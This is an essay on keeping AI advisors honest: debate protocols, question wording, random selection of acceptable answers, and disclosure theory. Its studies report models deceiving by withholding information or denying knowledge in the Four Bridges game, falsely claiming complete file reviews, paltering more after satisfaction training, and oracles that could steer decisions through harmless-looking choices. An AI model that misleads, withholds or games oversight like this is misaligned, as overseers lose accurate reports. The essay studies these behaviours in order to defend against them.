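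*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from number theory. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take impractically long. RSA encryption relies on the same difficulty. Bob has to challenge one range, and will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so her lie takes very little effort.

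The proposed remedy limits the opponent to estimating probabilities. One advisor, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The opponent, the estimator, says how likely those claims are to be true, separately and together. The prover then has to pick a claim and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

Suppose the prover tells the hospital board that the treatment harms none of ten groups of patients. The overall figures show that it harms exactly one group, but neither advisor can tell which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to name a group and would be wrong nine times out of ten. The estimator can instead say that the claim about each group is 90 per cent likely to be true, but that the ten claims cannot all be true.

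The prover might pick one group and say that 90 per cent is too low. If the claim about that group is true, the prover gains the difference of 0.1, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9. On average it earns

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If it says that 90 per cent is too high, it also earns 0, so the prover can't profit from a flaw that it can't locate.

In the full protocol, the prover breaks the chosen claim into still smaller ones, and this repeats until a person can judge what is left. The prover also receives some reward at the start if the estimator finds its main claim plausible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward close to what its correct answers would earn, without needing much more computing power than the prover.

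An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims that come up and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, if each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

An argument from many trials can be stable. Suppose 20 of 30 trials favour a treatment, and the claim is that most do. The claim fails only if at least five of the favourable trials are wrong. In the worst case, exactly five of the 20, chosen at random, are wrong. Each trial then has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the claim is certain to fail, which is four times as likely, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 20 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 20, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step can add up to a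 20 per cent doubt about the conclusion.

The estimator can defeat an unstable argument by casting a little doubt on every part, even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated false one. As a result, some true advice won't get through to the board.

The guarantee also has practical drawbacks. The bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra claim per step, so each step must contain few claims. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks with each layer of argument. With ρ at 4 and five layers, it is 1/4<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.0002, which would be a very weak training signal. The result is mathematical, and the original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected.

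Debate can also have difficulty when pieces of evidence share a weakness. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including debate's co-inventor Geoffrey Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that debate may not work on questions without clear criteria, because existing versions have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. If ten trials of a treatment all used the same faulty blood test, each might survive a debate about its own methods, and the board could wrongly count them as ten independent successes.

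### Formats without an opponent

Two advisors that disagree could also try to work out together who is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea from human mediation. Two models that gave different answers look for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they differ. In each of up to five rounds, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

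The format was tested on 620 expert-level questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judge's accuracy averaged 62.1 per cent when the models cooperated, 57.0 per cent when they wrote without seeing each other's arguments, 49.2 per cent when they debated, and 19.6 per cent when the judge had no help.

Debate therefore did no better than tossing a coin between the two answers. Cooperation did no better than always accepting the answer of the stronger model in each pair, which would have scored 64.6 per cent. Cooperation's lead over debate also varied widely between pairs. It was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

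The advisors had largely taken over the decision from the judge. They reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. In more than a third of all cases, the agreed answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. When two advisors agree on a mistake, the judge has no reason to look for it, whereas a debate at least shows the judge that there is something to dispute.

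The format also assumes that the advisors want to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues say that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both cooperation and debate, but they didn't test one. A dishonest advisor could hold its position until the honest one gave way. Stronger judges also needed cooperation less. With one of the pairs, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for stronger ones. A board with its own experts may therefore learn more from hearing the advisors disagree than from receiving a joint answer.

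A person can also question a single advisor without relying on its arguments. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a format in which explanations alone don't count as evidence. The person chooses and carries out small checks, accepts the claim only after enough have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the advisor says, this limits how often the person will accept one.

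For example, an advisor might multiply two large tables of numbers. A random test exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five tests at most about 3 per cent of the time. More tests would make that rarer, but they would also give the person checking more chances to make a mistake and reject a correct product. Someone who carries out each test correctly 99 per cent of the time will accept a correct product about 95 per cent of the time after five tests, and 82 per cent of the time after twenty.

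Checks like this are hard to find. If a conference timetable breaks only one of its 1,000 requirements, a random check has a one in a thousand chance of finding the problem. The hospital board has no such check for the claim that a treatment is worth its side effects, although it could randomly check parts of the advisor's report, such as whether its figures match the published trials. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one AI model checked another, and the accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models but not others. They haven't yet tested the format with people.

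## How the wording of the question shapes a narrow answer

An advisor that may only answer yes or no can't object to a badly worded question, as it or its opponent could in a debate. Its answer has almost no meaning without the question, because "yes" asserts whatever the question asked. "Does the treatment halve the risk of death?" is 43 characters long and, at 5 bits per character, can carry up to 215 bits, while the reply carries one. Restricting the answer doesn't restrict the question, so any mistake in the question carries over into the reply.

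### Four faults in a question

The question may rest on a false assumption. Suppose the board asks, "Is the benefit for patients over 65 large enough to justify the cost?" when no trial enrolled anyone over 65. A "yes" means that the benefit is large, and a "no" suggests that it is small, but nobody has measured it. Linguists call such a built-in assumption a presupposition.

A list may also leave out the right answer. If the board offers doses of 20, 40 and 60 milligrams and the best dose is 10, an honest advisor may pick 20 because it is the closest. The board then mistakes 20 for the dose the advisor recommends.

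The advisor and the board may read a vague word differently. If the board asks "Is the treatment safe?", the advisor may answer yes because fewer patients die with the treatment than without it. But the board may have been asking whether serious side effects are rare.

Finally, the question can describe the same outcome as a gain or a loss. The board could ask whether to pay for a treatment that raises survival from 98 to 99 per cent, or describe the same treatment as cutting deaths from 2 to 1 per cent. This does harm only if the description sways the advisor's choice of answer or the board's reading of it. By contrast, false assumptions, missing options and vague words can mislead the board even when the advisor is honest and knows everything relevant.

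### How wording affects people

The best-known evidence that people choose differently when the same outcomes are worded as gains or as losses comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22 per cent chose that programme.

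People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10 per cent for this effect. Offering a list of answers can have a much larger effect. Schuman and Presser asked people what children most need to learn to prepare for life. About 62 per cent chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only about 5 per cent gave that answer without one.

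The order of questions also affects the answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Fifty per cent said Clinton was honest when the poll asked about him first, and 57 per cent when it asked about him after Gore. For Gore, the figures were 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent when he came second.

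### Which way language models lean

Language models don't simply copy the human tendency to agree. Braun gave five models, the largest being GPT-4o, the same legal questions in several wordings. A neutral wording offered both answers ("valid" or "void"), and others named only one ("Is this clause valid?"). The table shows how often each model rejected the named answer in English.

| Model | Neutral question | "Is it valid?" | "Do you disagree that it is valid?" |
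|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral-24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

Braun concludes that the models were biased towards the word "no", whatever it meant. But in the last column, where a model had to answer "yes" to reject the clause, all five did so more often than under the neutral wording. The models seem instead to lean towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

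Some models seem to favor a particular answer word regardless of how the question is worded. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether using a tool was a wise choice, then reversed the question. Four of them mostly answered "no" to both versions.

Telling these explanations apart requires varying the wording and the answer options independently. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with ten models, 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action in some questions and whether they opposed it in others. "Yes" came first in half the prompts and "no" in the other half. A further set of prompts used neutral labels, such as A and B, for the two answers.

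Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always towards "no") to 1. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the printed order for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias of only −0.08 on the same test, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when letters replaced "yes" and "no". In a yes/no question the word and the verdict always go together, so a preference for affirming and a bias against the word "yes" can cancel out. The direction of the bias differs between models, and Huang concludes that no fixed correction would work for all of them.

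The wording had the most effect on dilemmas where a model barely favored one verdict over the other. When a model strongly favored one verdict, it usually gave that verdict under either wording. For the hospital board, this means wording is most likely to determine the verdict in close cases.

A negative question makes a bare answer even harder to interpret. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, had eight models answer questions about moral stories in six languages with a yes or no followed by a sentence. The yes or no contradicted the sentence in 3.3 per cent of replies to plain questions, but in 31.3 per cent of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" A board that asked "Isn't the treatment safe?" and received only a yes or no might easily act on the opposite of what the advisor meant.

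### Lists without a right answer

Models often choose from a list with no correct option even when they have permission to refuse. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics problems. They told nine models to abstain if no option was right and said that a wrong choice would lose a point. The models still picked a wrong option between 9.9 and 52.2 per cent of the time.

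Ignorance doesn't explain all of this. On problems that each model had solved every time when the right answer was listed, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2 per cent of the time when it was missing, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4 per cent. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Telling the models that the list might contain no valid answer helped much more, and cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 31.2 to 9.1 per cent. The board could easily add such a sentence to its own lists.

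Plausible wrong options are probably the hardest for models to reject. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" for 93 to 100 per cent of lists of random wrong options, but for only 7 to 37 per cent of lists from a legal dataset. A doctor would have written a hospital's list of doses, so its options would be plausible.

An extra option can also change the result even when it isn't chosen. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each item on a list. Adding one option typically changed the odds between the right answer and its main rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even an option that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability had an effect.

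Listing the rival twice, in different words, had the largest effect. The right answer's probability barely changed, from 66 to 64 per cent, while the rival's original entry fell from 34 to 24 per cent because the paraphrase took part of its share. Someone who wanted the hospital to choose treatment A could therefore list treatment B under two names. Rajput and colleagues duplicated only wrong answers, so they don't show whether this would work against a right one.

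Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option removed the dependence on the list. But choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than giving Jev the whole list.

### False assumptions and earlier answers

A free-text advisor can challenge a false assumption in a question, but it often doesn't. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions ranging from neutral enquiries to demands for an article supporting the claim. Models from 2025 with reasoning turned on failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70 per cent when the wording was most insistent. A yes/no format leaves the advisor no room to object, but the board might not have received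 an objection in free text either.

A model's earlier answers stay in the conversation and can act as assumptions behind later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently* (a different Armstrong from the oracle researcher), tested this with 22 open models. He inserted either "yes" or "no" as the model's reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked something else about chess. The earlier answer shifted the next one, towards "yes" for some pairs of questions and towards "no" for others. Only that one word differed between the conversations, so it must have caused the shift.

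If the advisor wrongly tells the board that a treatment is well studied, that answer may affect what the advisor later says about safety. The board can avoid this by starting a new session for each question. Asking many questions isn't a problem in itself. When Rajput and colleagues put up to 128 other questions in the same request, Jev's answers barely changed, apparently because Jev handles each question separately.

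Kang tried to test the effect of question order in one small model, but the model's answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, which left little room for an effect to appear.

### Multiple choice against open answers

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tests whether narrow formats make models more sensitive to wording. Ten models answered questions about political issues in both multiple-choice and open form. The questions varied in their use of loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while the underlying issue stayed the same. The table shows how often the change in wording moved a model to the other side of the issue.

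| Models | Multiple choice | Open text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

These figures suggest that narrow answers are less stable. But the open-text figure for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on which AI judge scored the replies. When the researchers built a political assumption into the question instead of changing a term, the effect was larger in open text for eight of the ten models. They caution that the task differs somewhat between the two formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

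A narrow answer can also vary less with the wording of the question than a written reply does. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models judge who was at fault in a social conflict, as told by someone who either admitted some blame or defended themselves. This difference in wording may not have changed the verdict much, but it did change the written replies. People who admitted blame got more reassurance, and those who defended themselves got more sympathy. A board that received only the verdict would not have seen that sympathy.

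No answer format therefore seems reliably less sensitive to wording. A single loaded word may matter more when the advisor must pick from a list, but a false premise may do more harm when the advisor has room to elaborate on it.

### Instability and exploitation

These experiments measure how much models' answers vary with the wording, but none tests an advisor that deliberately exploits a badly worded question. The models had no incentive to reach a particular verdict, and their errors reflected general tendencies, such as favouring "no". The nearest finding comes from Sathyanathan and colleagues, who examined 240 replies that supported false claims. In 43 per cent of them, the models' reasoning showed them selecting favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. They attribute this partly to the models' tendency to agree with users, which is closer to flattery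 than to a deliberate attempt to mislead.

The difference matters because rewording a question exposes unstable answers but, like the two-session check for flattery, may miss a strategic advisor. Such an advisor could choose the meaning of "safe" that suited it and use that meaning under every wording.

### Who writes the question

A hospital board may not know enough to word a good question, so it might ask the advisor to help. This gives the advisor back much of the influence that the narrow format took away. If the advisor can choose among 1,024 suitable wordings, its choice can carry 10 bits of information before it answers. It could propose a question whose honest answer is "yes" and whose wording makes that answer sound like a recommendation. It could also supply the answer options and leave one out to keep the board from choosing it.

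No experiment seems to have measured how far a misleading advisor can steer people this way. Rinberg and colleagues found that a small model recovered more problems when a larger model both wrote and answered the yes/no questions, but the larger model was trying to help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested a different use of questions, in which an AI posed them to make people reflect on its advice.

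*AI-Voyager* (2026) offers some evidence from interviews with people who explored proposed rules for AI using an AI system that suggested follow-up questions. One participant followed a suggestion about a 60-day limit on keeping data and began to wonder what happened to the data afterwards. Participants felt that their final judgements were their own, but the suggestions influenced which issues they considered. One participant said they would want to choose their questions more deliberately in a real decision.

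An experiment could give an advisor a hidden goal, restrict it to yes-or-no answers, and vary whether the participant, the advisor or a neutral third party writes the question. Comparing participants' decisions across the three conditions would show how much influence the advisor regains by writing the question. Until someone runs this experiment, the board would be wise not to let an advisor help word the questions it will answer.

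### Asking the opposite, and asking again

The board could ask "Should we adopt the treatment?" and, in a new session, "Should we reject the treatment?" One "yes" and one "no" would be consistent. Two answers of "no" would suggest that the wording determines the answer and that the advisor may be nearly undecided, which a single yes/no answer would have hidden.

Consistent answers to a question and its reverse don't prove that the answers are sound, as GPT-5.6-Luna's hidden preference for affirming shows. Reversing a question also leaves its presuppositions in place. "Is the benefit for patients over 65 large enough?" and "Is it too small?" both assume that there is a benefit.

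Random rewording has a similar weakness. If a program picks at random from ten versions of the question, nobody can tune the wording to get a particular answer, but versions that all ask the question in the same direction may share a bias. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, five rewordings that kept the original direction gave much the same results as the original question, and only reversing it revealed the four models that favoured "no". The ten versions should therefore include reversed ones, written by people who disagree about the treatment. If the board asks all ten, a program should combine the replies into one verdict, because ten separate answers would let the advisor convey up to ten bits.

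Another option is to let the advisor answer freely and narrow the answer afterwards. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, and a second model then recorded which course they had chosen. Models from two companies agreed on 99.3 per cent of these readings. A board could do the same and see only the recorded verdict. However, Huang used this method to measure models' judgements, not to protect anyone from manipulation. A persuasive advisor could try to influence the model that reads its text.

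### Fixing the question in advance

A hospital could use one standard question for every treatment, such as "Would this treatment reduce deaths within 30 days among our adult patients by at least half a percentage point?" This replaces vague words with a definition and stops anyone from trying different wordings until one gives the answer they want. If a manager instead tried five wordings, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of producing a wrong "yes", the chance of getting at least one wrong "yes" would be 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 per cent.

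However, any flaw in the standard question affects every decision. The example above ignores side effects, and it would lead the hospital to reject a treatment that saved many lives only after the first month. The hospital would need to review the question from time to time, preferably when no particular treatment was under discussion.

### Letting the advisor reject the question

The board could allow a third answer, "the question is defective", so that an honest advisor could flag a question with a false assumption, a missing option or a word with two meanings. This would raise the maximum information in an answer from 1 bit to log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. The third answer wouldn't help when the same outcomes can be described as gains or as losses, since both versions of the question are accurate.

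Current models may use such an answer badly. Kim and Jung's models refused too rarely, but training or telling a model to look for false assumptions may make it refuse too often. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that caught more false assumptions also rejected more true ones. When tested on assumptions from questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 per cent of the false ones but accepted only 31 per cent of the true ones. On simpler factual questions, the figures were 94 and 76 per cent.

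They also judged that about 13 of 100 real questions to a chatbot contained a false assumption. If the board's questions were similar and each rested on one assumption, the cancer figures imply that only about 17 per cent of "defective" verdicts would be correct, and the figures for simpler questions imply about 37 per cent.

A false alarm does little harm if someone can check the question quickly. The board could have its pharmacologist look for the fault and rewrite the question without the advisor's help. It should also count how often the advisor calls a question faulty, because an advisor could do this to avoid answering.

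## Which answer is given, and on which questions

Even a well-worded question can have many good answers, and the advisor decides which one the board receives. It can use that choice for its own purposes without giving an answer that fails a check. It can also choose which true facts to mention and which questions to answer honestly.

### Two good options with different side effects

*How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), a forum post by Simon Fischer, proposes a way to get useful answers from an untrustworthy oracle. A commenter, Gwern, objected with an example in which scientists ask the oracle for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. MongoDB and PostgreSQL are both respectable products, but Gwern says MongoDB shipped with insecure default passwords long after PostgreSQL had fixed that problem. The oracle recommends MongoDB every time and truthfully praises its flexibility.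 Nobody changes the password, outsiders copy the backups, and soon thousands of people are running the oracle without its safeguards. The scientists had checked the plan carefully but saw nothing suspicious in the choice of a popular database.

Gwern described this as one bit of influence, because the oracle chose between two databases. Another commenter replied that the oracle would need more than one bit to be sure of deciding something so important. An oracle with one bit of freedom chooses between two acceptable plans drawn at random. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, the oracle can get MongoDB 75 per cent of the time, because both plans lack it only one time in four. With ten plans to choose from, it can get MongoDB almost every time.

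The advisor's freedom therefore depends on how many answers would be acceptable, not on their length. A 3,000-character report leaves the advisor no freedom if only one text is acceptable, which is why Christiano proposed asking for the shortest proof. If any of 1,024 drug names would be acceptable, the advisor has ten bits of freedom, even though each name is only two words long.

Such side effects can arise without any hidden aim. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) examined which financial advisory firms language models recommend. Among the recommended firms with more than 100 employees, 64.0 per cent had misconduct disclosures on record, compared with 22.6 per cent of all firms that size. When a model could search the web, it recommended smaller firms with cleaner records. The models probably just named firms that appeared often in their training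 data, but a customer who asked for a good local adviser wouldn't have noticed the pattern.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) gives an example with a clearer incentive. A model advised on a research programme at a company whose chief executive would earn a bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $30,000 short, and the model's reasoning included the fact that ending the programme would save $75,000. The case for ending it was that past spending was a sunk cost and that proven products offered better short-term returns. A reader who saw only these respectable reasons couldn't tell whether the bonus had mattered. This single trial illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

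### Choosing at random above a quality bar

Fischer proposes accepting any answer above a quality bar but preventing the advisor from choosing which one. Suppose 1,000 dosing schedules meet all of a hospital's requirements, and 10 of them harm patients in some way the requirements don't cover. If the hospital picks one at random, the risk of harm is 1 per cent. If an advisor with harmful goals chooses, the risk is up to 100 per cent.

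The hospital could ask the advisor for a list of acceptable schedules and pick one at random. But the advisor might list only the ten harmful ones, and the hospital wouldn't know how many schedules the advisor had left out.

Fischer suggests using a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a number in an apparently random way. The hospital picks such a formula at random, with results from 1 to m, and accepts only schedules that meet its requirements and produce the number 1. A program can check both conditions. The advisor can't change the number a schedule produces, so each schedule has a 1 in m chance of surviving. If the formula scatters the schedules independently, the results are:

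| m | Acceptable schedules that survive, on average | Chance that a harmful one survives | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0% | 37% |

When m is 100, even a hostile advisor can do harm less than 10 per cent of the time. When m is 1,000, the risk is about the same as for a schedule picked at random, but the hospital often gets no schedule. The method then resembles a quantilizer, a proposed AI design that picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the best one.

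For the filter to work well, m must be far larger than the number of harmful answers but smaller than the number of acceptable ones. Fischer thinks acceptable answers usually far outnumber harmful ones, because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise that very few acceptable answers should contain one.

If 500 of the 1,000 schedules were harmful, drawing one at random would still do harm half the time, and commenters disputed that harmful answers are rare. Gwern argued that insecure plans vastly outnumber secure ones, so even an oracle with no bad intentions would often produce an insecure one. Another commenter doubted that dangerous answers are rare for very ambitious tasks, which tend to involve technology that could itself take over the world. Fischer agreed that the method suits only modest goals and called it a last resort.

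The remedy is also hard to enforce. A program must recognise acceptable answers, which it can do for a dosing schedule but not for a judgement about whether a treatment is worth its side effects. Nobody knows how many harmful or acceptable answers there are, so m is a guess. In free text, the advisor could also reword a harmful plan thousands of times until one version produced the right number, so the hospital would have to insist on a fixed template.

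The advisor can also withhold answers. If it says that no schedule survives at m = 1,000, the hospital will be tempted to try 100 and then 10, and at m = 10 a harmful schedule gets through about two times in three. Fischer suggests asking several oracles and retraining or replacing any that are found to have withheld an answer, but concedes that the oracles might all follow the same strategy.

### Reporting only favourable facts

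An advisor that writes a report also chooses which facts to include. Rogers and colleagues, who defined paltering as misleading people with true statements, measured how well it works in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth at most $44 million for ordinary housing but over $60 million for commercial use, which the buyer planned. When the students asked directly about the planned use, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered with statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before".

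| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading statement | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, worked about as well as lying. Before Rogers and colleagues revealed the buyer's real plans, sellers whose buyer had paltered trusted the buyer as much as sellers who had been told the truth. The buyers followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would choose to palter. In a separate online experiment, 71 per cent of participants paltered when that was their only way to mislead a buyer, and 55 per cent lied when lying was the only way, even though lying offered a better chance of a sale.

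One of the five researchers, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors report who collected the data, three of the four say she did not collect data for either experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.

### When silence is bad news

The sellers could have protected themselves by noticing that the buyer hadn't answered the question. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows what happens when a rational buyer assumes the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. Suppose the seller has a box that may hold up to 100 apples, and can stay silent or be vague but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more.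 If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to disclose the exact number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result, which economists call unravelling. Suppose a treatment saves between 0 and 10 lives a year, with every whole number equally likely, and an advisor that wants the board to adopt it can prove the true figure. If the board took silence to mean the average, 5, an advisor with a figure of 6 or more would disclose it. Silence would then mean a figure from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5, so an advisor with 3 or more would disclose too. The same reasoning repeats until the board takes silence to mean 0.

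This works only if the board knows that the advisor has the information. Suppose the treatment's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the advisor has evidence of it with probability p. The advisor stays silent when the value is below some threshold t, which must equal the board's estimate after hearing nothing:

t = [0.5(1 − p) + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t].

If the board thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the advisor has evidence, an informed advisor can hide about the worst 41 per cent of results. Even if the board is 99 per cent sure, the advisor can hide the worst 9 per cent. A similar problem arises when the board doesn't know how many facts the advisor has. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) analyses this case. If the advisor reports six favourable trials and the board knows there were ten, it should assume that the other four went badly.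 But if the board has no idea how many trials there were, the six look like strong evidence.

The board also has to know which way the advisor leans, or it can't tell what the worst case is. The cost of disclosure has to be low enough too. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure is an equilibrium only if nobody would do worse by disclosing at a cost than by revealing the worst possible news at no cost. In a yes/no format, the advisor can't volunteer anything, so the board can't infer bad news from its silence. The board can partly fix this by asking whether any trial went against the treatment, since the advisor would then have to lie to hide one.

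Penalties for withholding information don't necessarily increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who must pay damages if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. When the damages or the chance of detection rise, the seller discloses less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing.

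### Selective truth in language models

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) ran a test that closely matches the disclosure theory. Four AI models had to spread out over three food rooms and one "death room". A model earned two points for having a food room to itself and lost one for entering the death room. One model knew which room was which, and the others didn't know that any model had this information.

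The informed model withheld its knowledge or misled the others in 73 per cent of 392 runs. Rates ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for three other models. Nobody had told the model to deceive, but it had been told that its information was secret and that it should maximise its score. It usually stayed silent or suggested that another model take the death room. Only one run was classified under false statements about a room's safety or the model's own knowledge.

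The researchers then told all the players that one of them knew where the death room was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and in GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 90 per cent to zero. But runs in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these the informed model denied knowing anything. Once the receivers knew that someone had the information, most models disclosed it, as the theory predicts, but some made false statements, which Grossman's seller can't do. The players were all AI models in a game, so a hospital board might get different results.

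Tests that count only false statements can also rank models badly. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review every file in a collection and report how they had done it. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the model didn't open every file. The table shows how five of the models reported these incomplete reviews.

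| Model | Falsely claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74% | 2% | 75% |

Claude Opus 5 does better than Grok 4.6 when omissions are counted along with false claims, although Grok looks by far the most honest of the five on false claims alone. Most of the benchmarks Shi and colleagues surveyed wouldn't show this difference, because they don't test for omission.

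Training can make paltering, which is misleading people with selective truths, more common and more harmful. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, rewarding models for user satisfaction nearly doubled the loss to users associated with a paltering answer. Paltering became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language they measured, ahead of unsupported claims. The experiment used old models, but there is still an incentive to please users.

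Developers can also deliberately train models to disclose information selectively. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to protect the people they represent by revealing less to the other side. A check of 500 replies from each model suggested that the trained agents did not make more false statements. This training is useful when an agent negotiates on someone's behalf, but a developer that sold one of the treatments could train its advisor to do the same. An instruction to be accurate made promoting conspiracy theories less effective, but it wouldn't rule out leaving facts out. An opponent in a debate could supply the missing facts if it knew them.

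### Right 99 times out of 100

An advisor can also answer dishonestly on just one question. Suppose the hospital asks 100 questions a year, 99 about supplies and rotas and one about whether to adopt the treatment. An advisor that answers the 99 correctly and misleads the board about the treatment scores 99 per cent. An honest advisor that makes one random mistake in 100 gets the same score, but its mistake will usually be about something minor.

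Average accuracy gives every question the same weight. If routine questions instead have a weight of 1 and the treatment question has a weight of 1,000, the selective advisor scores 99/1,099, or 9 per cent. The honest advisor scores 99.9 per cent in a year when its one mistake is on a routine question.

Weighting helps only once someone has discovered the mistake, and a single failure could be bad luck. Suppose the board initially gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that its advisor always misleads it on the most important question, and expects an advisor that doesn't to get that question wrong 1 per cent of the time. One wrong answer on a treatment raises the probability that the advisor is misleading it to about 9 per cent, and a second raises it to about 91 per cent, but two such mistakes may be more than the hospital can withstand.

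The hospital would catch the problem sooner if it audited answers before acting on them. If it checks ten of its 100 answers at random, it has only a 10 per cent chance of checking the one that matters. If the advisor misled it once a year, the advisor would have a 48 per cent chance of going undetected for seven years. The hospital should therefore always check the answers with the highest stakes. But it may not know which questions matter to the advisor's goals, and the choice of database in Gwern's example would have looked routine, so it should also check some routine answers at random.

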